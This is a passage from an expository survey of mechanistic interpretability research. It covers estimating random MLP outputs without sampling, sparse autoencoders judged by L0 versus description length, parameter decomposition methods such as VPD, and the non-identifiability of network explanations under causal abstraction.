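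The clearest success so far is for untrained networks. In *Estimating the expected output of wide random MLPs more efficiently than sampling*, Wu, Lecomte and colleagues (2026) studied multilayer perceptrons (MLPs), layered networks in which every unit connects to every unit in the next layer. They chose the weights at random and estimated each network's average output without running it.

Their algorithm tracks the statistical distribution of the activations from one layer to the next. It describes this distribution by its cumulants, which are the averages, the variances and covariances, and then measures of how far the distribution departs from a bell curve. Tracking more cumulants takes longer but makes the estimate more accurate if the network is wide. Wu and colleagues proved that for a fixed depth, and when high accuracy is needed, the algorithm's running time grows as *n*/ε², where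 *n* is the number of units per layer and ε is the typical error. The running time of sampling grows as *n*²/ε². For networks with 256 units per layer, the best versions of the algorithm were around 1,000 times more efficient than sampling with two hidden layers, and 10 to 100 times more efficient with four. With eight hidden layers, the most detailed versions did worse than sampling.

ARC then organised a public contest to improve on these results. In the first phase, the networks had 32 layers of 256 units. In *predicting a network without running* (August 2026), the participant jamesrahenry reports that efficient sampling methods did better than pure formulas. One team calculated that even a perfect version of the standard formula method would have finished only about fifth. AIcrowd's *Phase 2 of the ARC White-Box Estimation Challenge is live* describes a second phase, open until October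 2026, whose networks have 16 layers of 1,024 units. This wider, shallower shape should suit formulas better. 504aldo's *Everything we tried* describes an entry based on cumulants that ranked around tenth on the second phase's public leaderboard.

Two teams in the first phase found by trial and error that multiplying the formula's answer by about 0.992 made it three times better. According to jamesrahenry, nobody can derive this number. It adds very little to the explanation's length and greatly improves the predictions, but no one knows what it corresponds to in the networks.

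Trained networks are much harder to estimate. ARC says good estimates are challenging "even for tiny models", and the 432-parameter network from AlgZoo is one of its open challenges. In a random network, the simplest cumulants usually matter most, but training can make specific complicated ones important. ARC's *Mechanistic estimation for wide random MLPs* suggests giving the estimator advice about which cumulants to track, and updating that advice after each training step. The advice might be a more structured distribution of weights, from which the trained network looks like a typical random draw.

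Such a distribution would compress the weights efficiently, but here the purpose of compression would be to separate their structure from their randomness. ARC connects this idea with sophistication, a measure related to Kolmogorov complexity. A string's sophistication is roughly the length of the shortest program that specifies a set in which the string is typical, so it leaves out the bits needed to pick the string from that set. A random string has a Kolmogorov complexity about as large as its length, because any program that prints it has to contain it. Its sophistication is close to zero, because "a random string of this length" captures everything regular about it.

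ARC doesn't think compressing the weights will work in quite this form. A network might begin by applying a one-way function (one that is easy to compute but practically impossible to reverse) to its weights. The rest of its behaviour could then depend on a pattern that is visible in the result but not in the weights, so the result would need to be compressed instead. ARC also expects that an adversary could disguise a finished network so well that nobody could recover its structure by examining the weights, so it plans to record the structure during training. ARC says it doesn't yet fully understand any non-trivial example of using structure in this way.

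*Returning to ARC* (2026), by ARC's executive director, Paul Christiano, describes the programme as two bets. The first is that everything a computer does has a good explanation, which he thinks is very likely. The second is that finding the explanation of a network's behaviour is not much harder than training the network was, and he gives this less than even odds. He puts ARC's chance of reaching its most ambitious goals before AI makes its researchers unnecessary at about 10%. If the programme fails, he sees a significant chance of finding out within 6 to 12 months.

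## Sparsity as a substitute for description length

Surprise accounting and compact proofs take a lot of work even for networks with a few hundred parameters. Researchers who study language models usually measure the length of an explanation in an easier way, by counting the parts it uses on each input. They call an explanation sparse if this count is small. Many of their sparse explanations come from sparse autoencoders (SAEs).

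### How a sparse autoencoder works

*Sparse but Wrong* (Chanin and Garriga-Alonso, 2026) gives the example of a language model reading the word "Canada". Its activations might be a sum of directions for "country", "North America", "starts with C" and "noun". An SAE has to find such directions from the sums alone, without a list of concepts to look for.

It takes a vector of activations *x* and produces a reconstruction x̂ in two steps:

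*a* = σ(W_enc(*x* − *b*) + *c*)

x̂ = W_dec *a* + *b*

W_dec is the dictionary, and each of its columns is an entry, a direction in activation space. The numbers in *a* give the strength of each entry on this input. Training adjusts both matrices and the constants *b* and *c* to reduce the squared distance between *x* and x̂.

The function σ sets most of the strengths to zero, and SAE designs differ in which ones they keep. A TopK SAE keeps a fixed number of the largest strengths on each token. A BatchTopK SAE keeps the largest across a batch of tokens, so some tokens can use more entries than others. A JumpReLU SAE learns a separate threshold for each entry and keeps every strength above it.

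L0 is the average number of dictionary entries that are active, meaning they have a non-zero strength, per token. Researchers choose it directly or through a penalty on active entries. They also choose the total number of entries in the dictionary. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (2026) distinguishes this total from the number of features in the network, which is unknown.

Sparsity became the standard target partly because it is easy to optimise. Researchers want an explanation that people can understand, but human ratings are slow to collect and provide no gradient for training. Counting active entries is quick, and a list of 50 entries looks like a shorter description than a list of 60.

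### Counting entries and counting bits

Whether the list of 50 really is shorter depends on the dictionary. Ayonrinde, Pearce and Sharkey (2024), in *Interpretability as Compression*, imagine sending a network's activations to a friend in two parts. One part lists the active entries for every token, and the other is the decoder, which contains the dictionary and turns the lists back into approximate activations. The sender transmits the decoder only once, so for a large dataset the lists make up most of the message. For each active entry, the sender has to state its strength, which takes B bits, and which of the D entries it is, which takes log₂ D bits. The list for one token therefore needs at most

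L0 × (B + log₂ D) bits.

If each strength takes 8 bits, 60 entries from a dictionary of 2¹⁵ take 60 × (15 + 8) = 1,380 bits, while 50 entries from a dictionary of 2²⁰ take 50 × (20 + 8) = 1,400, so the sparser description is longer. The order of the entries carries no information, and a code that uses this fact needs about 1,108 bits for the 60 entries and 1,186 for the 50, so the sparser description is still longer.

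Taken to the extreme, sparsity leads to a dictionary with one entry for every text the network could read. L0 is then 1, and the explanation contains nothing except a list of cases. Ayonrinde and colleagues compare this with more reasonable ways to describe the activations of GPT-2, a small language model from 2019, at 7 bits per number:

| Description of one token's activations | L0 | Entries to choose from | Bits |
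|---|---|---|---|
| An ordinary SAE | 65 | 25,000 | 1,405 |
| The activations themselves | 768 | none to name | 5,376 |
| One entry for every possible text of 128 tokens | 1 | 50,257¹²⁸ | about 2,006 |

They give 13,993 bits for the last row, but that figure multiplies the 7 bits for the strength by the 1,999 bits for naming the entry, while their formula adds them. The SAE has the shortest description with either figure, but it is the only one of the three that loses information, since it accounts for 93% of the variance in the activations.

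These figures leave out the bits needed to describe the dictionary. GPT-2's activations have 768 numbers, so a dictionary of 25,000 entries at 8 bits per number takes about 154 million bits. Spread over 500 million tokens, that is 0.3 bits per token, small enough to ignore. If a dictionary gains an entry with every new text, its size per token never becomes negligible.

### Choosing an SAE by its description length

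Ayonrinde and colleagues propose choosing between SAEs by the number of bits needed to describe an input instead of by L0. The researcher first decides how much reconstruction error to tolerate and trains SAEs of various widths and sparsities that stay within that limit. She then rounds the feature strengths as coarsely as the limit allows and calculates how many bits each SAE needs for an average input. The SAE that needs the fewest bits is the MDL-SAE.

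They add a requirement that doesn't come from compression, which they call independent additivity. If *e* gives the explanation of a set of active entries *z*₁, *z*₂ and so on, then

*e*(*z*₁ + *z*₂ + …) ≈ *e*(*z*₁) + *e*(*z*₂) + …

The requirement is that someone who understands each entry separately also understands them together, as someone who knows the words "big", "blue" and "ball" understands "big blue ball". Otherwise, a reader would have to learn how entries interact, and 25,000 entries form more than 300 million pairs. This requirement rules out decoders that combine entries in complicated ways, even if they compress better. An ordinary SAE meets it because its decoder only adds entries together.

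The experiment used MNIST, a collection of handwritten digit images. Among SAEs with the same reconstruction error, those with a high L0 and few entries learned small fragments or dots, while those with a low L0 and many entries learned near-copies of whole digits from the collection. The SAE with the shortest description fell in between, and its entries looked like pen strokes that several digits could share. Strokes are a sensible way to divide up handwriting, so the bit count agreed with human judgement better than L0 did. But these SAEs compressed images, not a network's activations, so there was no mechanism for them to get right or wrong.

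Ayonrinde and colleagues also work through a case of feature splitting, in which a larger dictionary replaces a general entry with several narrower ones. Suppose the activations contain two features, A and B, each present on 10% of inputs. One SAE has an entry for each. Another has three entries that never occur together: "A without B", "B without A" and "both". Both SAEs reconstruct the activations perfectly. The number of bits for an entry is the entropy of whether it is active, and for this example it comes to:

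| A and B occur together on | L0, two entries | L0, three entries | Bits, two entries | Bits, three entries |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% of inputs (unrelated) | 0.20 | 0.19 | 0.94 | 0.95 |
| 8% of inputs (strongly related) | 0.20 | 0.12 | 0.94 | 0.69 |

L0 always favours splitting, whereas description length favours it only when the features are strongly related. That is an improvement, but if A and B are the features the network really uses, description length still favours the wrong dictionary in the second row. This happens because the code describes each entry separately, so that people can understand each one on its own. A code that took the relationship into account would need 0.68 bits with either dictionary, so it would give no reason to choose between them.

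Ayonrinde and colleagues say in a footnote that they cannot guarantee that an SAE's features are the "true" factors that generated the activations.

### A wrong dictionary with a lower error

Chanin and Garriga-Alonso tested whether sparse dictionaries are true by building activations from features they had chosen. Their main model has 50 features, whose directions are all at right angles to each other. The most common feature is active on 34.5% of inputs and the rarest on 5%, and the features are randomly correlated. The true L0, the average number of features active at once, is 11.

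They then trained BatchTopK SAEs with 50 entries, enough for every feature. With L0 set to 11, the SAE recovered all the features exactly. With L0 set to 18, it recovered many of them, but some entries were mixtures of features. With L0 set to 5, every entry was a mixture, and the entries for the most common features were the worst.

The SAE with 5 active entries had a reconstruction error of 2.73. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso also built an SAE by hand from the 50 true directions, and with the same limit of 5 active entries, its error was 4.88. Researchers usually compare SAEs by plotting error against L0 and preferring the lower curve, but the correct dictionary has a higher error than the wrong one at every L0 below 11.

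A smaller example with two features shows why mixing reduces the error. The features are at right angles, and each has strength 1 when present. Only the first is present on 40% of inputs, both are present on another 40%, and neither is present on the rest. The SAE can use only one entry per input. If that entry points exactly along the first feature, the SAE perfectly reconstructs inputs with only the first feature but misses the second feature whenever both are present.

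| Direction of the entry | Error, first feature only | Error, both features | Average error |
|---|---|---|---|
| The first feature | 0 | 1 | 0.4 |
| 0.6 of the first, 0.4 of the second | 0.308 | 0.077 | 0.154 |

The tilted entry has some error on every input, but only a little on those with both features, so its average error is less than half as large. No entry that points along a single feature can have an average error that low.

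Chanin and Garriga-Alonso prove that the same thing happens with any number of features. Suppose entry *i* is active on some inputs where feature *j* is present but the limit on L0 leaves *j* out. Tilting entry *i* towards *j* by a small amount ε reduces the error on those inputs in proportion to ε. It increases the error on other inputs, but only in proportion to ε², which is much smaller. A small enough tilt therefore reduces the total error, so the correct dictionary is not a local minimum. In one experiment with five features, they started training from the correct dictionary with L0 set to 1.8 instead of the true value of 2, and training moved the SAE away from that dictionary.

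The mixing in that experiment also followed the correlations. When one feature tended to occur with the other four, each of their entries gained a positive amount of it. When it tended not to occur with them, they gained a negative amount, and when the features were unrelated, there was no mixing. The proof doesn't fully explain this, because it predicts a positive tilt between any two features that ever occur together. But the proof omits the constant *b*, which can supply the average amount of a missing feature. Only departures from that average would then be worth mixing in, and these have the same sign as the correlation.

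Negative mixing would be common in a language model, because most subjects are unrelated. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso suggest that an entry for French poetry might contain a meaningless negative amount of Harry Potter. They suspect this is one reason researchers often get disappointing results when they try to steer a model by strengthening a single entry.

### Looking for the right L0

The proposed repair uses the overlap between mixtures. If two entries both contain 0.3 of the same third feature, the cosine similarity between them is 0.09 instead of 0. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso therefore average the absolute cosine similarity over all pairs of entries. In the 50-feature model, this average is lowest when L0 is 11, so a researcher could find the true value without knowing the features.

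They applied the method to two small language models, Gemma-2-2b and Llama-3.2-1b, using SAEs with 32,768 entries. As L0 rose, the average overlap fell steeply and then levelled off at an L0 of around 200. In more than 100 tests of how well a few entries predict a labelled property of a text, performance peaked at about the same L0. Most of the public SAEs they looked up have an L0 below 100. If 200 is right, these SAEs contain the kind of mixtures seen in the toy model.

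The evidence from language models is weaker than that from the toy model, because nobody knows which features language models use. The tests show that an L0 of 200 is best for predicting properties that people chose to label. The overlap measure assumes that the true features are nearly at right angles, so it could mislead if related features point in similar directions. For one layer of Gemma, the curve was so flat that it ruled out only L0 values that were clearly too low. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso recommend using the measure alongside other tests.

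There may also be no single correct L0. In the toy model, an SAE with only 25 entries did best with an L0 of about 7.6, the average number of the 25 most common features that are active at once. In Gemma, an L0 of 750 seemed to make some entries cleaner and others more mixed. Starting training with an L0 that is too high is safer than starting with one that is too low. SAEs whose L0 fell from 20 to 11 during training recovered the true features, but those whose L0 rose from 2 to 11 kept many of their mixed entries.

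### Absorption and splitting

An SAE can also use fewer active entries when features form a hierarchy. Every text that begins with "ab" also begins with "a", so an accurate description would use one entry for "a" and another for "ab". The SAE can instead build the "a" direction into the "ab" entry and leave the "a" entry off. Researchers call this feature absorption. The "a" entry then looks like a detector for texts that begin with "a", but it has unexpected exceptions, such as texts that begin with "ab".

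*A Testable Theory of Atomic Features* (Peng, Kleinberg and Garg, 2026) gives an example from a model that turns texts into vectors. In an SAE with 512 entries, one entry was active on nearly all inputs that begin with "a", including 96% of those that begin with "ab". In an SAE with 2,048 entries, the general "a" entry was active on only 24% of the "ab" inputs, while a separate "ab" entry was active on 87% of them. The direction of the "ab" entry contained a good part of the direction for "a".

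Peng and colleagues found that the general "a" entry came back in even larger SAEs, where they also allowed more entries to be active at once. When they allowed as many active entries in the smaller SAEs, the entry didn't disappear. These results count against the conclusion, drawn by many researchers, that entries simply become narrower as dictionaries grow. They fit Chanin and Garriga-Alonso's diagnosis that too strict a limit on L0 causes the errors.

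Description length reduces the incentive for absorption if the code accounts for the hierarchy. Ayonrinde and colleagues consider a code that says whether an animal is present and, only if one is, whether it is a bird. If 20% of inputs contain an animal and a quarter of those are birds, this code uses an average of 0.88 bits per input. Separate entries for "bird" and "other animal" use 0.90. The hierarchical code is shorter even though it has more active entries, so a researcher minimising L0 would not choose it.

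### When sparsity selects the right dictionary

Peng and colleagues also prove that sparsity can identify the true features. Suppose every activation vector is exactly a sum of at most K features from a list of M, and the features' directions are distinct enough that the features can be recovered from the sum. Suppose also that every combination of K features occurs, with varied strengths. Then any other dictionary that reproduces all the activations exactly must use at least K entries on some input, and at least 2K if it has fewer than M entries in total. Peng and colleagues call the maximum number of entries used on any input the "description length", although it is a count of entries, not bits.

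They give the example of someone who sees a tree beside a pavement every day and invents one word for the pair. The word saves space until she has to describe a tree on its own. Then she has to add a second word meaning "without the pavement", when a single word for "tree" would have been enough.

The theorem requires exact reconstruction, so it doesn't conflict with the toy model. The SAE could reconstruct activations exactly with 11 active entries, and it found the true features. With 5 it had to approximate, and the best approximation used false ones. The theorem also requires the features to occur in every combination. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) points out that, without further assumptions, no method that only learns to reconstruct activations can reliably separate two features that always occur together. Minimizing description length would merge them too, since one entry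 takes fewer bits than two.

Real SAEs are inexact, so Peng and colleagues extend the theory to dictionaries that are too small and only approximate the activations. With suitable sparsity, these should still recover the most common features. They tested this on two large embedding models, with dictionaries from 512 to 131,072 entries. About 70% of the directions in an SAE with 4,096 entries had a close match in every larger one. SAEs trained on different collections of text shared between 26% and 59% of their directions. The overlap was at most 15% for directions found by principal component analysis, an older method that doesn't look for sparse descriptions.

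This is good evidence that SAEs find something stable and not just accidents of the training data, but it doesn't show that the network uses what they find. A direction can be present in the activations, and in every SAE trained on them, without affecting anything the network does later.

### Would description length have chosen correctly?

Nobody appears to have tested full description length on Chanin and Garriga-Alonso's toy model. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso argue that description length couldn't choose an L0 for a dictionary of a given size, because the method of Ayonrinde and colleagues only compares SAEs with nearly equal error, and changing L0 changes the error. The closest test, which Ayonrinde and colleagues cite, concerned dictionary size rather than L0. In 2023, Trenton Bricken and colleagues at Anthropic found that, on artificial data, a measure of entropy changed direction at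 dictionary sizes that matched the true number of features.

A code that also pays for corrections would get round the problem of unequal error, and we can estimate what it would have chosen. Let each active entry take 14 bits, 8 for its strength and 6 to pick it out of 50. The wrong dictionary with 5 active entries takes 70 bits per input and leaves an error of 2.73. If the corrections look like random noise spread over the 50 feature directions, reducing this error to ε takes about 25 log₂(2.73/ε) further bits. The correct dictionary can reduce its error by using more entries, and needs all 11 to remove it. If the six features it omits at an L0 of 5 contribute equally to its error of 4.88, the totals are roughly:

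| Error allowed | Wrong dictionary, with corrections | Correct dictionary, with as many entries as it needs |
|---|---|---|
| 2.73 | 70 bits | 112 bits |
| 1 | 106 bits | 140 bits |
| 0.1 | 189 bits | 154 bits |

The shortest description uses the true features only if the researcher insists on a nearly perfect reconstruction. If she tolerates more error, it uses false ones, just as sparsity did. The exact figures depend on the assumptions, but the reason for the reversal doesn't. When an approximate reconstruction is enough, mixtures can provide it with a shorter description than the true features can.

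This is a problem for language models because SAEs reconstruct their activations far from perfectly. Corrections for the reconstruction errors would take up much of the description, and researchers leave them out because nobody can interpret them. In practice, researchers therefore use the kind of error tolerance at which the shortest description of the toy model is wrong.

### Splitting up the weights

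Even a perfect SAE would describe only the values that pass through a network, not the steps that produce them. *Interpretability in Parameter Space* (Braun, Bushnaq et al., 2025) applies the idea of a short description to the weights instead. It treats all of a network's weights as one long vector and splits it into a sum of vectors of the same dimension, called parameter components. A component might hold the knowledge that the sky is blue, even if that knowledge is scattered over many neurons in several layers. Removing that component should not change the network's output on an input about something else.

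Braun and colleagues' method, attribution-based parameter decomposition (APD), splits a network's weights into components that add up to the original weights. It aims to make each component as simple as possible and to need as few of them as possible on any input. Braun and colleagues derive these three requirements from the minimum description length principle. They tried APD on three toy networks with known mechanisms, including one that computes more functions than it has neurons and one that spreads its functions over several layers. APD recovered the mechanisms with small errors, but it required too much computation for larger networks.

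Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues (2026), in *Interpreting Language Model Parameters*, introduce a successor called adversarial parameter decomposition (VPD) and apply it to a language model with four layers and 67 million parameters. To save memory, VPD splits each weight matrix into subcomponents of rank one, which respond to a single direction in their input and write to a single direction in their output. It has four requirements:

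| Requirement | Meaning | How training encourages it |
|---|---|---|
| Parameter faithfulness | The components add up to the network's weights | An extra component holds any remainder, and a penalty keeps it small |
| Minimality | The network needs as few components as possible on any input | A penalty on each component's importance |
| Mechanistic faithfulness | Any set of components that includes the needed ones gives the network's output | Ablations of the other components in many combinations |
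| Simplicity | Each component contains as little machinery as possible | The limit to rank one, and a penalty on frequent use |

A second network estimates how important each subcomponent is at each token, on a scale from 0 to 1. A subcomponent with an importance of 1 must stay unchanged, while one with an importance of 0 should be removable, wholly or partly, whatever happens to the other unimportant ones. Testing every combination of removals would take far too long, so VPD tests some at random and also searches adversarially for those that do the most damage.

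### The lookup table

Bushnaq and colleagues use a counterexample to show why the ablations are necessary. For each input in the training data, one could invent a component that gives the right output on that input but has nothing to do with how the network works. Adding one more component, equal to the network's weights minus all the invented ones, makes the components sum to the original weights. A single component is then enough to reproduce the output on any training input, but the components are only a lookup table and explain nothing about inputs outside the training data.

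Suppose a network multiplies its input by a single weight, 3, and its training inputs are 1 and 2. The lookup table splits the weight into a component of 3 for the input 1, another component of 3 for the input 2, and a remainder of −3. On the input 1, the first component alone gives the correct output of 3, and according to the table the other two don't matter. Removing both does leave the output at 3, but only because they cancel each other out. They do matter individually, since removing only the remainder raises both the weight and the output to 6.

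A decomposition with a single component of 3 passes every such test. So does any decomposition whose unimportant components have no effect, because then it doesn't matter which of them are present. Removing all the unimportant components together is a much weaker test, and the lookup table passes it on every training input.

VPD's penalties for length would not have excluded the lookup table. The table uses only one component on each input, which is the minimum, and the penalty on frequent use even favours it. For a component that is fully important on *n* inputs, this penalty is proportional to *n* log₂(1 + *n*). One component that serves 200 inputs contributes about 1,530, while 200 components that serve one input each contribute 200 in total. The penalty is meant to separate unrelated mechanisms that share a component, but on its own it would favour splitting components until every input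 had its own.

Counting the bits needed to write down the components would penalize the lookup table, because it needs a new component for every training input. The same penalty ruled out an SAE with one entry per text. But a table for a small set of inputs could still be short. Ablation rules out the table regardless of its length, just as intervening on the toy network removed the counting rule's advantage.

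Braun and colleagues had already described a similar counterexample, in which the invented components are networks that specialise in different tasks. They also stated the stricter condition that excludes it. But APD used gradients to estimate whether a component mattered, and these estimates can be wrong. VPD tests the condition directly on a sample of ablations.

### How well the decomposition holds up

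VPD found about 10,000 subcomponents that have any effect in the language model, of which an average of 205 are important at each token. The original model has a loss of 2.71. With all the subcomponents present and only the remainder removed, the loss is 2.72. With only the important subcomponents present, it is between 2.94 and 3.02, depending on the threshold for importance. The original model's loss was in that range 8% to 12% of the way through training, so the sparse version has lost a good deal of what the model learned.

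At equal sparsity, VPD reproduced the model's behaviour better than transcoders did. Bushnaq and colleagues note that this comparison was somewhat unfair, because they trained VPD to match the model's outputs and the transcoders to match the activations in each layer. When they trained both with the same objective, VPD was no longer ahead at every level of sparsity, but it still did better than the transcoders when trained on one measure and tested on another.

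The adversarial tests are more revealing. An algorithm searched for the most damaging way to ablate subcomponents that VPD had labeled unimportant. Bushnaq and colleagues measured the damage by KL divergence, which is zero if the ablated model's predictions match the original's and grows as they diverge.

| Steps of adversarial search | KL divergence |
|---|---|
| 20 | 0.83 |
| 40 | 1.35 |
| 80 | 3.84 |
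| 160 | 25.3 |
| 320 | 40.2 |

A divergence of 0.83 means that, on a typical prediction, the ablated model gives the original model's predicted token a bit less than half the probability that the original gave it. At 40.2, the two models' predictions have almost nothing in common. So removing certain combinations of "unimportant" subcomponents destroys the model's behaviour, and a long enough search finds these combinations.

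Bushnaq and colleagues want the decomposition to be more robust, but they don't think it should be perfectly robust. Thousands of inactive circuits each leave a small amount of interference, and an adversary can make it all add up in the same direction. For a decomposition to be robust even to this, almost everything would have to count as important. They suggest requiring robustness only to the ablations that people would realistically perform, and accept that the resulting short description is "*mostly* mechanistically faithful". They don't know how much robustness is needed for explanations of single inputs to combine into an explanation of the whole model.

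The amount of robustness they require makes a large difference to the length of an explanation. In one case study, they examined how the model closes the angled bracket in "< u , v >". When they kept only what the model needs with everything else absent, 14 subcomponents were enough to predict the closing bracket after "v", but this explanation failed completely under adversarial ablation. When they required robustness for a closely related prediction, the bracket after "u", the explanation had 162 subcomponents. The 14 include some of the main pathways, since removing two of them from the full model reduced the probability of the bracket from 0.547 to 0.046. But anyone who chose the shortest explanation that gives the right output would have missed most of the computation.

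In another test, Bushnaq and colleagues changed the output of a single subcomponent to make the model complete emoticons with a surprised face. The edit worked, which is evidence that the subcomponent does what they thought. But they chose the task because the model seemed to have subcomponents devoted to it, and conventional fine-tuning on 947 examples gave the same result with fewer side effects.

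### Short weights and short computations

VPD looks for a short description of the weights that a network uses on each input. Bushnaq and colleagues say that they really want a short description of the computation, and that the length of the weight description is "merely a proxy measure" for the length of the computation's description.

Rank and description length can differ even in a small network. Bushnaq and colleagues discuss a theoretical construction that packs 64 circuits, in groups of eight, into layers of 21 neurons. The eight circuits in a group can add up to a matrix of rank one, so a method that counts ranks would count eight separate mechanisms as one simple component. They noticed signs of this in practice, where some subcomponents took part in two unrelated computations. They added a penalty on frequent use to separate these computations, but they expect that rank may fail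 as a measure of simplicity in other ways they haven't found yet.

A list of subcomponents also leaves out how the network combines them. The diagrams in the case studies show how strongly each subcomponent influences later ones, but nobody could calculate the model's output from a diagram alone. That would require an account of what happens at each nonlinear step, where the effect of one subcomponent can depend on which others are active. A decomposition with few subcomponents could still need a very long account, and neither L0 nor the number of important subcomponents would measure its length. Bushnaq and colleagues consider how to measure the simplicity of a component's computation in general an open problem.

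## How many explanations fit the same network

Researchers use simplicity, however they measure it, to choose among explanations that fit a network about equally well. How much this choice matters depends on how many such explanations there are and how much they differ.

### Identifiability

In statistics, a parameter is identifiable if different values of it always predict different data. Suppose a model is *y* = (*a* + *b*)*x*, and measurements show that *y* = 6*x*. Then *a* + *b* = 6, but *a* = 1 and *b* = 5 predict the same measurements as *a* = 4 and *b* = 2, so more data can't distinguish them. A preference for simplicity narrows the choice, but the result depends on how simplicity is measured and isn't evidence about the real value of *a*. Minimising *a*² + *b*² makes both parameters 3, while minimising the number of non-zero parameters makes one of them 6 and the other 0, but doesn't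 determine which.

*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025), named after a brain-scanning study that found apparent emotional responses in a dead fish, extends the definition to explanations of networks. Someone who wants an explanation has to specify a distribution μ of questions about the network, a set of allowed explanations, and a measure D of how far an answer is from the truth. The error of an explanation *e* is then

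L(*e*) = E_q[D(the network's answer to *q*, the answer *e* gives to *q*)],

averaged over questions *q* drawn from μ. The explanation is identifiable if exactly one member of the allowed set has the lowest error, apart from differences that everyone agrees to ignore.

If all the questions are about outputs, the toy network's explanation is not identifiable, because the counting rule, the paired comparisons and the crossed comparisons (x₁ with x₃, x₂ with x₄) all have zero error. If we add questions about the first layer, only the paired comparisons still have zero error. More generally, when some allowed explanation has zero error, adding questions can only reduce the number of such explanations, and allowing more kinds of explanation can only increase it.

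### Counting every explanation of a tiny network

Méloux, Maniu and colleagues (2025), in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, counted the explanations that pass the field's usual tests. They trained networks on logic gates such as XOR, keeping the networks small enough to list every candidate explanation.

They followed two strategies that researchers use on larger models. In "where-then-what", the researcher looks for a circuit that reproduces the behaviour, then works out which logic gate each part computes. In "what-then-where", she starts with an algorithm, such as a particular arrangement of gates, and looks for the parts of the network that hold its intermediate values. She tests the match by swapping activations between runs.

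In one XOR network, 85 circuits reproduced the network's behaviour perfectly. They had an average of 535.8 valid interpretations each, or about 45,500 combinations of circuit and interpretation. A second strategy, which mapped algorithms to the network, found 159 perfect mappings.

A circuit can have several interpretations partly because the network doesn't determine which activations count as "true". A neuron whose activation is high only when both inputs are 1 computes AND if high means true, and NOT AND if high means false. XOR can also be written as several formulas, such as (*p* OR *q*) AND NOT (*p* AND *q*), or (*p* AND NOT *q*) OR (*q* AND NOT *p*).

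The number of explanations grew with network size and fell when a network had to learn several tasks. But ambiguity remained in every setting, including after longer training and with noise. Neither simplicity nor sparsity singled out one explanation.

Méloux and colleagues did not test a complete description length, which would count the bits for the circuit, its gates and the mapping from activations to truth values. This measure would break many of the ties. But if the shortest explanation were only a few bits shorter than the next, a different description language could reverse their order, as it did for the two circuits for a switch.

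*Characterizing Mechanistic Uniqueness and Identifiability Through Circuit Analysis* examined which conditions produce equivalent circuits, again in small networks trained on logic tasks. Networks with wider hidden layers had many more equivalent circuits. Training methods that encourage sparsity were only weakly correlated with uniqueness. Networks trained on simpler tasks had one causal pathway but more redundant circuits, so a single causal pathway can still be described in many ways.

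### Causal abstraction and interchange interventions

The swapping test comes from causal abstraction. In this theory, an algorithm is an abstraction of a network if some mapping between their states meets Geiger and colleagues' condition that disturbing the network and then translating the result should give the same outcome as disturbing the algorithm.

Researchers usually check it with interchange interventions. They run the network on a base input and a source input, copy some activations from the source run into the base run, and record the output. Then they make the corresponding change in the algorithm and compare the results. For the toy network, suppose the base is 1, 0, 1, 1 and the source is 0, 0, 1, 0. In the base, only the first pair has values that differ, so the network's output is positive (0.01), meaning "no". Copying the first two units' activations from the source sets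 both to zero, and the output becomes 0. The corresponding change in the paired-comparison algorithm replaces "x₁ and x₂ differ" with "x₁ and x₂ match". Both pairs then match, so the algorithm also predicts 0. Interchange intervention accuracy is the share of such tests in which the network and the algorithm agree.

In the toy network, we could read the algorithm's variable directly from two units. In a trained network, a variable may be spread over many neurons. Researchers therefore train a mapping that converts a layer's activations into new coordinates, swap some of those coordinates, and convert the result back. They normally require the mapping to be linear, like a rotation, although the theory also allows nonlinear mappings.

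### A mapping that can find any algorithm

Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025) proved in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* that without a limit on the mapping, the test excludes almost nothing. Under their assumptions, any algorithm that solves a task is an abstraction of any network that solves it.

The main assumption is that no two inputs produce the same activations in any layer, so the activations identify the input. A sufficiently complex mapping can use them to compute the value that the algorithm's variable should have on that input, and put it in a chosen coordinate. After a swap, the mapping can convert the coordinates into whatever activations make the network produce the required output. The network provides only activations that identify the input and a way to produce each output, and the mapping performs the rest of the algorithm's computation.

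The proof also assumes a countable set of possible inputs, at least one state in each layer that leads to each output, and enough room in the network for the algorithm's steps in the right order. Sutter and colleagues consider these assumptions reasonable for real models, and they prove that transformers with random weights almost surely keep all inputs distinct, ignoring rounding. The toy network's first layer doesn't keep them distinct, because it has only nine activation patterns for sixteen inputs. No mapping from that layer, however complex, can recover whether x₁ matches x₃, so we could reject the crossed comparisons.

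Sutter and colleagues also trained mappings and tested them on new examples, because a proof that a mapping exists doesn't show that anyone could learn it from a limited number of examples. One experiment used the toy network's task, with lists of four numbers in place of single digits. The accuracy of the paired-comparison algorithm fell substantially in the third layer with linear mappings, but was nearly perfect in every layer with nonlinear ones. With nonlinear mappings, it exceeded 80% even in a network with random weights. For an algorithm that stores the whole of x₁, accuracy with nonlinear mappings stayed at around 50%, which Sutter and colleagues think happened because those mappings were too small.

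The other main experiment used Pythia language models with 31 to 410 million parameters. Given a sentence such as "Friends Juana and Kristi found a mango at the bar. Kristi gave it to", the model should continue with "Juana". The proposed algorithm has one intermediate variable, which records the order of the names. Nonlinear mappings aligned this algorithm perfectly with models of every size before training, when the models could not do the task. The models could not have learned the algorithm yet, so the mapping must have supplied it.

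### What a limit on the mapping achieves

The claim that a network implements an algorithm therefore has no content unless we limit how complex the mapping can be. This is the best argument for compression as a criterion. It requires only that the explanation describe computation done by the network rather than by the researcher's mapping. It doesn't assume that the world is simple or that short explanations are usually true.

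The training history of the largest Pythia model supports the argument. An eight-layer nonlinear mapping gave nearly perfect alignment at every stage of training. Mappings with one or two layers succeeded only later in training, and linear mappings came close to perfect alignment only in the fully trained model. The complexity needed for good alignment therefore reflected what the model had learned, but the accuracy of the eight-layer mapping did not.

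But the limit we choose also determines the answer. Whether the third layer of the network in the comparison task still represents the two comparisons depends on whether we allow nonlinear mappings. Requiring linear mappings assumes that networks store information linearly, but several studies have found features that they store nonlinearly. Sutter and colleagues conclude that there is no principled way to balance complexity against accuracy. They point to an earlier dispute about probes, small models trained to read a property from a network's activations. A complex probe can learn the property on its own instead of finding it in the network. One proposed solution was to measure a probe's description length.

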